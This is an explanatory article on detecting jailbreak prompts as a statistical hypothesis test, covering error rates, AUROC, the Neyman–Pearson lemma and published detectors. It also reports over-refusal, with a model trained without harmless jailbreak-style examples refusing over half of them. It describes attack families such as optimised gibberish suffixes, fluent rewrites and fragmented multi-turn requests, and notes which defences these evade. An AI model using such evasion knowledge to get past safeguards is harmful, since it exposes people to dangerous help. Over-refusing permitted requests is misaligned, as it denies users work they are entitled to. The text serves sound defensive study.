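# Detecting jailbreak prompts as a hypothesis test

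## What is a jailbreak prompt, and what is a hypothesis test?

A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make an AI model do something its safety training or other safeguards are meant to prevent. A jailbreak detector is a program meant to distinguish these prompts from ordinary inputs, usually by computing a number from each input and flagging the input if the number is too high. Statisticians have had a theory of this procedure, called hypothesis testing, since the 1930s. The theory covers which number to compute, what mistakes result from using it, and the fewest mistakes any detector could make.

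### Language models and their safeguards

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Computing the probabilities produces intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers called activations, and some detectors examine these instead of the text.

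Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, from which it learns facts and procedures, some of them dangerous. They then train it on example answers and ratings of answers, which turns it into an assistant that refuses harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Most of the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. Refusal training makes harmful answers very improbable for requests like those in the training data, but does so much less reliably for requests that look different.

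Developers therefore put other safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists alignment of the model itself, sandboxing, blocking safeguards, and monitoring. The strength of safeguards differs a good deal between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under 300 dollars.

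### What makes a prompt a jailbreak

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, formally defines a jailbreak. The model is a function $M$ from prompts to responses, and $P_{\text{harm}}$ is a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to this prompt and submits the result, $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if a human or automatic judge finds that the response $M(P_j)$ fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge compares the response with $P_{\text{harm}}$ without seeing $P_j$, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

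Under this definition, whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on the response. A detector that sees only the prompt can at best test for an attempt, and many attempts fail. The definition also excludes undisguised requests for something forbidden, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should count them as attacks.

Xu and colleagues sort more than thirty published methods by how the attacker creates the prompt. Some attackers run a search guided by the model's own probabilities or gradients (measures of how a small change in the input would change the output), and the resulting prompts often include strings that look like noise. Others make small edits to spacing or word order. Others have a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request, which produces fluent prose. Other methods use handwritten pretexts, stock templates in many variants, prompts aimed at a particular model's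 weaknesses, such as a language that was rare in its training data, or conversations that approach the forbidden subject over several turns.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by mechanism instead: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. That list is probably better for explaining why a model complies. For detection, how the prompt was made seems to matter more, because it determines what traces the prompt carries. Automatic search tends to produce improbable text, while a polished paraphrase does not. Xu and colleagues also observe that attacks built on human-designed strategies reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. They add that most published attacks need only the public chat window or programming interface.

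### Where a detector can sit

A detector can examine the prompt before the model runs. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, a 2025 survey of defences by stage, notes that prompt-level defences work with any model and any language, so operators can update them as attacks change. However, such a detector can use only the words of the prompt. A detector inside the model uses the model's activations as it processes the prompt, in the hope that they reflect what a request is about even after heavy rewording. This requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has but most customers don't.

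The remaining place to detect a jailbreak is the response. Harm is easiest to recognise there, but the model has already produced some of it by then, so the detector has to be quick. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, puts one classifier on the input and another on the output. At every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold. In automated tests, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on Claude.ai's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

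A check can also run after the answer is finished, which is too late to block the answer but early enough to act on the account. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude then rates the conversation. This takes little extra compute, because the model still holds the conversation in memory. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so the share of real misuse caught could be higher or lower.

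### The test and its two errors

A hypothesis test is a rule for choosing between two explanations of where an observation came from. Here the observation is a prompt $x$. The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that $x$ is benign, meaning that it comes from the distribution $P_0$ of inputs the operator wants answered. The alternative $H_1$ is that $x$ comes from the distribution $P_1$ of attacks. The test rejects $H_0$ only if the evidence against it is strong enough, so this choice of null suits an operator who answers prompts by default.

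The detector computes a score $s(x)$, which statisticians call the test statistic, and raises an alarm when $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write most of the detectors they study in this form. They set $\tau$ by scoring a sample of benign prompts and picking the value that only a chosen share of them, such as 5% or 1%, exceeds. (Live traffic may not behave like the sample, which is a large subject of its own.)

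A detector can make two types of error. Flagging a benign prompt is a Type I error, and the share of benign prompts flagged is the false-positive rate. Missing an attack is a Type II error. The share of attacks flagged is the detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or the power of the test. A detector can avoid one type of error entirely by flagging nothing or flagging everything, but its rate of the other error is then 100%. Benchmarks also have to account for this trade-off. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models jointly on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

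The theory of the two errors comes from the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not lead us wrong too often in the long run, rather than for a test that could show whether any particular hypothesis is true. They compared the two errors to a court's risks of convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control and minimise the two risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them. A 1% false-positive rate therefore means that, in the long run, the test flags about 1% of benign prompts. It does not mean that a flagged prompt has a 99% chance of being an attack, because that chance also depends on how rare attacks are.

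Neyman and Pearson also assumed that what matters is how often an error occurs, not which case it affects, though they acknowledged in a footnote that errors could be valued differently. The assumption fits jailbreak detection imperfectly, because blocking a toxicologist during an emergency does more harm than blocking a joke.

### A worked example

Suppose that scores for benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for attacks follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The two bell curves overlap, but a typical attack scores higher than about 98% of benign prompts, so the detector seems good.

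To get a false-positive rate of 5%, the operator puts the threshold at 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. An attack exceeds it if its score is no more than 0.355 standard deviations below the attack mean, which happens about 64% of the time. In general, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\alpha$ for the false-positive rate,

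$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi\left(2 + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right).$$

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 36% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 37% | 63% |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

Each row shows the same detector at a different threshold. The pair of rates at each threshold is called an operating point. An operator who can tolerate one false alarm per thousand benign prompts will miss six out of seven attacks.

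Catching 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would require the means to be about 4.7 standard deviations apart instead of 2. The figures that Sharma and colleagues report (over 95% of jailbreak attempts refused, with 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals) correspond roughly to a gap of 4.3 standard deviations. This estimate assumes normally distributed scores and attributes every refusal to the classifiers, although the model refused some of those attempts by itself.

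### ROC curves and AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing produces the diagonal, while a good detector's curve rises steeply from the lower left corner and then flattens out. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. In the example, the attack's score minus the benign prompt's score is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$.

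So a detector can have an AUROC of 0.92 and still catch only 14% of attacks at a low false-positive rate, because the AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including rates of 30% or 60% that no operator would accept. False-positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC, so a detector that catches every attack in that range gains at most 0.01 there over one that catches none.

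Real scores can give a much lower detection rate than bell curves with the same AUROC would. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK, a detector that uses activations, on Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Against one family of attacks that append a machine-optimised suffix to the request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942. Normal curves with equal spread and that AUROC would give a detection rate of about 72% at a 5% false-positive rate, but the measured rate was 11.4%. Nearly all the missed attacks scored just below the threshold, so lowering it enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% (from 27 to 38 of 500 benign test prompts) raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 100%. The AUROC doesn't show that such a jump exists, or whether the threshold is above or below it.

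### The best possible score

How should one choose the score? For the case where both distributions are known exactly, Neyman and Pearson settled the question. Write $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ for the probabilities (or densities) of the prompt $x$ under the benign and the attack distribution. The best score is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

which measures how many times more probable the prompt is as an attack than as a benign input. Their result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is that no test with the same false-positive rate has a higher detection rate than the test that flags the prompts whose ratio exceeds a constant $k$.

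The proof is an exchange argument that compares the prompts flagged by the likelihood-ratio test with those flagged by a rival test with the same false-positive rate. Removing the prompts that both tests flag leaves two sets with equal total probability under $P_0$. Every prompt left in the likelihood-ratio test's set is more than $k$ times as probable under $P_1$ as under $P_0$, while every prompt left in the rival's set is at most $k$ times as probable. The rival therefore catches fewer attacks at the same false-positive rate.

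In the worked example, the ratio for a score of $s$ is $e^{2s-2}$. The ratio rises with the score, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on the ratio. The detection rates in the table are therefore the best that any rule based on this score can reach.

Even in simple problems, a test that uses a plausible but wrong statistic can miss more real effects. Neyman and Pearson considered a test, at the 1% level, of whether a normal population with a known mean has a larger spread than supposed, based on five measurements. If the true standard deviation is twice the supposed one, the best test misses this 42% of the time. A test that uses the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, misses it 49% of the time.

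The lemma also explains what went wrong with the suffix attacks on Llama-2. About 89% of them had scores inside a narrow band that held only 11 of the 500 benign prompts, so the likelihood ratio was high inside the band and low above it. Flagging only the prompts in that band would have caught about 89% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of about 2%. However, choosing the band would have required seeing the attacks first, and 11 prompts are a small sample for estimating the false-positive rate. A higher score is stronger evidence of a jailbreak only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score, which detector designers mostly assume.

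### A floor under the errors

Even the likelihood ratio cannot separate distributions that overlap. The course text *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) presents the Neyman–Pearson lemma as a bound on the sum of the two error rates. For any test whatsoever,

$$\text{false-positive rate} + \text{miss rate} \;\geq\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For each prompt $x$, a test either flags it, which adds $p_0(x)$ to the sum of errors, or passes it, which adds $p_1(x)$. Choosing the smaller value for every prompt gives the smallest possible sum of errors, which is $1 - \mathrm{TV}$.

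In the example, the bell curves cross at a score of 1 and the total variation distance is about 0.68, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.32. The threshold of 1.00 in the table reaches that minimum, with both error rates at 15.9%. Few operators would choose it, because it blocks about one in six benign prompts.

The detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance. In the example, this allows a detection rate of up to 69% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the best test reaches only 37%. Because the bound is loose at the low false-positive rates operators care about, a large distance doesn't by itself mean that a detector will work well there. The bound is more informative when the distance is small. If the distance is 0.1, no detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches more than 11% of attacks.

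The distance of 0.68 is between the score distributions, and the prompt distributions may be further apart. Any rule that uses a score is also a rule about prompts, so the score distributions can never be further apart than the prompt distributions, but with a poor score they can be much closer together. The same applies to activations, which the model computes from the prompt. They contain no information about the prompt that the text lacks, but they may make that information easier for a simple program to use.

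### Neither distribution is known

All of this assumed that someone could write down $p_0$ and $p_1$, but nobody can do that for prompts. An operator can collect millions of benign prompts, yet a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{500}$ possible values. Almost every long prompt in the collection occurs only once, so counting can't give the probability of the next one. The attack distribution is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what people will invent next month, and partly on which detector they are trying to get past.

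Neyman and Pearson had already considered tests against a whole set of alternatives, where one rule is sometimes best against all of them. In the worked example, a threshold on the score is the best rule for any attack mean above 0, and only the detection rate changes. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would be 26% for a mean of 1 and 91% for a mean of 3. If some attacks score lower than benign prompts, no single rule is best against every attack. Tehabsim and colleagues found such attacks when they adapted a detector called HiddenDetect to Llama-3, a later model from Meta. Its AUROC against the same family of suffix attacks was 0.09, which means the attacks scored below benign prompts about nine times in ten. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught none of them.

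For such cases, Neyman and Pearson could offer only a compromise between the rules that are best against each alternative, possibly weighted towards the alternatives that seem more probable beforehand. A developer who tunes a detector on last year's attack families is similarly treating attacks like those as more probable, usually without assigning probabilities.

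## What exactly are the two hypotheses?

Researchers define the boundary between "benign" and "attack" prompts in at least three ways. The same detector, with the same scores and threshold, can have very different error rates depending on which definition the evaluator uses.

### Four kinds of prompt

A prompt's wording can be plain or jailbreak-style, and its aim can be harmless or harmful. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompt-answer pairs covering all four combinations. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same scheme to train a guard model, a separate language model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The examples and counts below come from WildJailbreak.

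| | Harmless aim | Harmful aim |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | How to avoid bacteria in raw sushi (50,050 prompts) | A list of undercover agents working abroad (50,050) |
| Jailbreak-style wording | Why left-handed people face bias, asked in code words with an instruction to drop earlier rules (78,706) | A patient's private therapy records, presented as memory research (82,728) |

To make the jailbreak-style prompts, the WildJailbreak team collected tactics from real chat logs and used language models to work several of them into each plain prompt. They did this for both harmless and harmful prompts, so a prompt's wording in this dataset is weak evidence of its aim. Wording is probably stronger evidence in live traffic, since people with harmless questions seldom need to disguise them.

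The common definitions of an attack divide the four cells as follows.

| What the detector should flag | Plain, harmless | Plain, harmful | Jailbreak-style, harmless | Jailbreak-style, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual form | null | null | alternative | alternative |
| Harmful aim | null | alternative | null | alternative |
| Disguised harmful requests | null | neither | null | alternative |

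The last row follows the formal definition from Xu and colleagues, which doesn't count undisguised requests as jailbreaks. But the operator doesn't want harmful undisguised requests answered, so they fit neither hypothesis, and an evaluator has to exclude them or decide which hypothesis to count them under.

Leaving a cell out of the training data can make a model refuse harmless prompts. The WildJailbreak paper fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions plus various parts of its dataset. With all four cells, the model refused 1.6% of harmless jailbreak-style test prompts. With only the two harmful cells, it refused 54.4%. Its refusal rate on plain harmless prompts that sound dangerous barely changed (10.0% against 8.8%), presumably because the ordinary instructions included plenty of plain harmless requests. The model lacked examples of harmless prompts in jailbreak style,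 and it seems to have learned to refuse the style.

### Form, aim and success

The best argument for testing form is that it is visible in the text, so the detector doesn't have to infer the user's purpose. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) argues that adversarial prompts have to depart from the patterns of ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) describes a malicious prompt as a reusable exploit joined to a harmful payload. Someone who tries an exploit on a harmless question may be testing it for later, which is a reason to flag jailbreak wording even when the request is harmless. This is a stronger reason to watch such prompts than to block them, because people also write elaborate role-play for fun.

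A prompt's aim is closer than its form to what most operators care about, and a test of aim also catches undisguised harmful requests that a test of form misses. Rao and colleagues label prompts by aim. So does *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark that counts a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as benign.

People disagree about a prompt's aim. Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 for whether the model had refused, but only 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful. Majority voting removes some of this noise, but the remaining labelling errors affect the measured error rates. If 2% of the prompts labelled benign are actually harmful, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-positive rate of 2%.

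The third possible target is an attack that succeeds. This target is the closest to actual harm, because a failed jailbreak produces no harmful output. But the same prompt can succeed against one model and fail against another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods against 12 models in *JailMeter* and found that smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions. Piet and colleagues let their prompt classifier label failed attempts either way.

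### How reliable are labels of success?

Huang and colleagues also checked the automatic judges that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak worked. They sent 660 attack prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, dropped the explicit refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining responses by hand. They counted a response as a success if the model understood the harmful question and answered it completely, clearly and on topic. On a sample of 100 responses, three annotators agreed well (kappa 0.86).

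They then judged the same responses with methods from earlier work, including those used by the benchmarks JailbreakRadar, HarmBench and StrongREJECT and by I-FSJ, an attack method whose evaluation relies on a guard model. Precision here is the share of the judge's declared successes that humans also labelled as successes, and recall is the share of human-labelled successes that the judge finds. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

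| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses declared successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 23.6% | 98.6% | 92% |
| HarmBench | 52.7% | 80.8% | 34% |
| StrongREJECT | 69.2% | 25.7% | 8% |
| I-FSJ | none declared | 0% | 0% |
| JailMeter | 93.2% | 94.5% | 22% |
| Human labels | | | 22% |

(The paper's text gives JailbreakRadar's precision as 29.09%, but that is the judge's accuracy.) An attack researcher could report a success rate of 92% or 8% on nearly the same responses, depending on the judge. The I-FSJ judge never labeled an attack successful and was still right 77.9% of the time, because most of these attacks had failed.

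Part of the disagreement is about definitions. JailbreakRadar's judge accepts almost any affirmative answer related to the question, while StrongREJECT's requires a specific and convincing one. JailMeter's score is somewhat flattering, since the same team wrote the criterion, labelled the responses and designed a judge to apply that criterion. Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't reliably help. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5.1, StrongREJECT's precision and recall both dropped to zero.

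This matters for anyone who evaluates a detector on "successful attacks". If they used JailbreakRadar's judge to select the test set from these responses, about three quarters of it would be failures according to the human labels, and the detection rate would mostly measure how well the detector catches failed attempts.

### Both hypotheses are composite

Settling on a target still doesn't produce two distributions. In the worked example with the bell curves, each hypothesis was a single known distribution, which statisticians call a simple hypothesis. A composite hypothesis allows a whole set of distributions. Benign traffic contains homework, code, poetry and toxicology in proportions that differ between operators and change over time, and different attack families produce very different text. With $\mathcal{P}_0$ and $\mathcal{P}_1$ for the two sets, the test is between

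$$H_0: x \sim P \text{ for some } P \in \mathcal{P}_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: x \sim P \text{ for some } P \in \mathcal{P}_1.$$

A strict 1% false-positive rate now has to hold for every distribution in $\mathcal{P}_0$, including the least favourable one. This is a much stronger requirement than a 1% average over all benign traffic. Suppose security questions make up 2% of benign prompts, and a detector flags 30% of them and 0.4% of other benign prompts. Its overall false-positive rate is just under 1%, even though people who ask about security have 30% of their questions flagged.

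Protecting every benign group from false alarms also limits how many attacks a detector can catch, because the total variation bound applies to each pair of benign group and attack family. If the total variation distance between toxicologists' questions and poisoners' disguised questions is only 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of the toxicologists' questions catches at most 21% of the poisoners'.

### Which side does the detector model?

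An anomaly test models only benign inputs and flags those that are improbable under that model. This is equivalent to treating $p_1$ as a constant in the likelihood ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, as if attackers picked their prompts uniformly at random. The advantage is that the test doesn't need examples of attacks, which can go out of date.

Ganguly and colleagues built such a test. It places each prompt in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, then measures how well the prompt fits among about 40,000 harmless ones. On AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful requests, two versions of the test had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97, while DuoGuard, a guard model trained on both safe and unsafe text, had 0.82. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless questions resemble each other, DuoGuard did better, with 0.84 against 0.58 and 0.68 for the two versions. The claim that harmful prompts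 must look atypical therefore holds for AdvBench but fails badly for XSTest.

A two-class test models both hypotheses and comes closer to the likelihood ratio than an anomaly test does, provided that future attacks resemble the ones in its training data. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compared the two approaches on activations from the end of six language models' responses. On the five larger models, at a false-positive rate of 5%, a simple classifier trained on safe and unsafe examples caught 90.5% to 96.4% of the unsafe cases, while the best anomaly test for each model caught 45.7% to 72.5%. Chen and colleagues report that doing without unsafe examples lowers AUROC by 0.04 to 0.08, which greatly understates the difference at a usable threshold. However, they include the classifier as an upper bound, and a new kind of attack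 could lower its detection rate.

Another weakness of anomaly tests is that unfamiliar text isn't always harmful. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from training, the AUROC of one of their anomaly tests fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, which means the test tended to rank harmful text as more normal than harmless text. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data brought the AUROC back to at least 0.96. This adjustment needs little data, but the test then no longer relies on benign data alone. Chen and colleagues also point out that safe data can't show whether a detector will separate safe from unsafe inputs.

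Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, turn the usual test around. They start from a stream of attack prompts and ask whether it comes from a known source, meaning a known attack method used on a particular model. With $P_1, \dots, P_K$ for the known sources and $Q_t$ for the distribution of the prompt at time $t$, their null hypothesis is

$$H_0: Q_t \in \{P_1, \dots, P_K\}.$$

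The null is composite, which determines how the test must combine evidence from the known sources. A stream from $P_1$ fits $P_2$ very poorly, so a test that rejected the null whenever any one source fitted badly would raise constant false alarms. Qian and colleagues reject it only if every known source fits badly, so the result depends on the best-fitting source. A false alarm in this test is a familiar attack mistaken for a new one. The test can't replace an ordinary detector, because harmless prompts don't come from a known attack source either and could also trigger it.

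### The same words from different people

Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4o mini hundreds of jailbreak prompts to study jailbreaks. A criminal who wanted the answers could have sent the same words, and a detector that reads only the prompt would have to give both senders the same score. If a share $q$ of the people who send a certain text mean harm, any fixed decision about that text is wrong for at least a share $\min(q, 1-q)$ of them. If researchers and criminals send the same mix of texts, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0, and the detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, however much training data the detector has.

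Dataset builders mostly avoid the problem by treating the label as a property of the text. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's label never changes, and Rao and colleagues drop items on which no two annotators agree. The resulting error rates describe prompts that can be labeled from their text alone, but live traffic also contains prompts that can't be.

One response is to define the label by policy, so that a prompt is benign if the operator would answer it for anybody. This is defensible for the worst requests, because a working nerve agent recipe is equally dangerous no matter who first asked for it, and anyone can claim to be a researcher. But a toxicologist whom the operator refuses under this policy no longer counts as a false positive, so the measured false positive rate falls even though the toxicologist still gets no answer.

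Another response is to examine the text more closely. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, train a guard model to write the strongest harmless and strongest harmful readings of a prompt, compare them and then choose. This can help when the decisive evidence is in the prompt but easy to overlook. It can't help when a harmless prompt and a harmful one have identical text. Their model also has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" even if the two readings are equally plausible.

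The remaining option is to test something larger than a prompt. Testing the exchange (prompt plus response) takes into account what the user would actually receive, whatever the user's motives. Testing the whole conversation makes more sense when an attack spans several turns. One method in Huang and colleagues' collection splits a harmful question into fragments that each look harmless, so there may be no single prompt that should be labeled a jailbreak. An account's history includes still more context, and may be the only way to distinguish a researcher from a criminal who sends the same prompt.

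In principle, a larger unit always allows a test at least as good, because adding context can never bring the two distributions closer together. But a careful criminal can imitate a researcher's history, and a larger unit requires the operator to keep and inspect more of everyone's private conversations. The meaning of the error rates also depends on the unit. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts and its errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 200 prompts has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once.

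## What in the prompt, or in the model's reaction to it, reveals an attack?

A detector needs a score even though nobody can write down the distribution of attacks or of benign prompts. The oldest approach uses one property that attacks seem to have and benign prompts seem to lack. Researchers have tried measuring how improbable the text is, how easily small changes stop the attack from working, how close the model comes to refusing, and how sure the model is of its first word.

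Most of the experiments use the same few attack families. GCG appends a gibberish-looking suffix found by automatic search. AutoDAN evolves readable text by repeated mutation and selection. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and PAP rewords it persuasively.

### Improbable text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

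$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. The detector flags a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the four tokens of a short prompt have probabilities 1/10, 1/2, 1/5 and 1/4. Their product is 1/400, so the prompt's perplexity is the fourth root of 400, or about 4.5. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token had a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity would be 100.

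A perplexity filter is an anomaly test. If benign prompts followed the language model's own distribution, and attackers drew every token at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the likelihood ratio for a prompt of $n$ tokens would be $(\mathrm{PPL}/V)^n$. A threshold on perplexity would then be the best possible test for prompts of a given length. GCG suffixes look somewhat like random tokens. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas, who proposed the filter in 2023, measured perplexities above 1,000 for nearly 90% of them, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six published defences.

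A long ordinary request can hide a short suffix. If a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/20 each, followed by 20 suffix tokens with a probability of 1/5,000 each, its overall perplexity is only about 60. A windowed perplexity filter measures short stretches, such as ten tokens at a time, and flags the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. A stretch inside this suffix would have a perplexity of 5,000.

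*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions. Both caught every prompt the optimiser produced, but they also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Harmless text can be improbable too, especially if it is short. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under the small model GPT-2, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

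Fluent attacks are the bigger problem for perplexity filters. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, ran a perplexity filter on successful attacks against Llama 2. It caught 98.6% of the GCG prompts and none of the AutoDAN prompts. For Vicuna, another open model, they report in their results table that the filter caught every PAIR prompt, but they write in the text that PAIR evades it. In another group's test on Vicuna, a perplexity filter left PAIR's success rate unchanged at 69%. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same split for instructions hidden in emails. Perplexity worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text.

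The AutoDAN result depends on the threshold. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* that perplexity caught 93% of AutoDAN prompts on Llama 2, but with a 30% false-positive rate. Candogan and colleagues used a threshold with false-positive rates of 0.25% and 3.6% on their two benign datasets. So AutoDAN prompts are somewhat less probable than ordinary ones, but not by enough for a filter to catch them at a false-positive rate an operator could tolerate.

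For other attacks, perplexity is either uninformative or lower than for benign prompts. Across six models, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.53 for one group of handwritten attacks, about the same as guessing. For Cipher, an attack that uses coded text in a fixed format, the AUROC was between 0.007 and 0.027, which means that nearly every Cipher prompt was more predictable than nearly every benign one. Flagging unusually low perplexity would have caught the Cipher prompts but missed GCG. A filter that flags both extremes has to split its allowed false alarms between them.

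### Attacks that stop working when edited

SmoothLLM, also from 2023, uses the fact that changing a few characters often breaks a GCG suffix. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, usually ten, and randomly changes about 10% of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a majority vote decides whether the prompt is an attack. If each edited copy defeats the attack with probability $a$, independently of the others, the detection rate is

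$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} a^t (1-a)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% for $a = 0.8$ and 15% for $a = 0.3$, so the vote easily catches fragile attacks but helps little against those that survive most edits.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, with $a$ replaced by the chance that the model refuses an edited harmless prompt. Candogan and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". On Llama 2, SmoothLLM with swapped characters caught 99.8% of GCG and 92.7% of AutoDAN prompts, but it also flagged 57.8% of the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval and 90.7% of the harmless questions in QNLI. These false alarms probably occurred because Llama 2 apologised for not understanding the garbled text. On GPT-4o mini, the method flagged 0.75% of the AlpacaEval instructions but caught 11% of GCG prompts.

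SmoothLLM's reputation depends partly on how researchers score it. Chen and colleagues assumed that its false-positive rate was zero, which raised the AUROC they reported. The false-positive rates that Candogan and colleagues measured on Llama 2 would make it useless as a filter for ordinary traffic.

### How the older defences fare in 2026

In their August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tried 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts on six open models. Four refused all 100 without any defence. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56.

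Besides perplexity and SmoothLLM, the audit covered three defences for single prompts. Erase-and-Check deletes increasingly long endings of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in, while Semantic Smoothing rewords the prompt. Both smoothing methods do this seven times and take a vote. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

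| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |

None of the defences helped consistently. The perplexity detector raised no alarm at any of its five thresholds, partly because Pratap and colleagues study only fluent prompts with perplexity in the normal range. They also exclude prompts that a user could make harmless by deleting one short stretch, and Erase-and-Check relies on that kind of deletion. The audit therefore shows how these defences perform against attacks outside their assumptions, but it gives little evidence of how often attackers still use gibberish suffixes.

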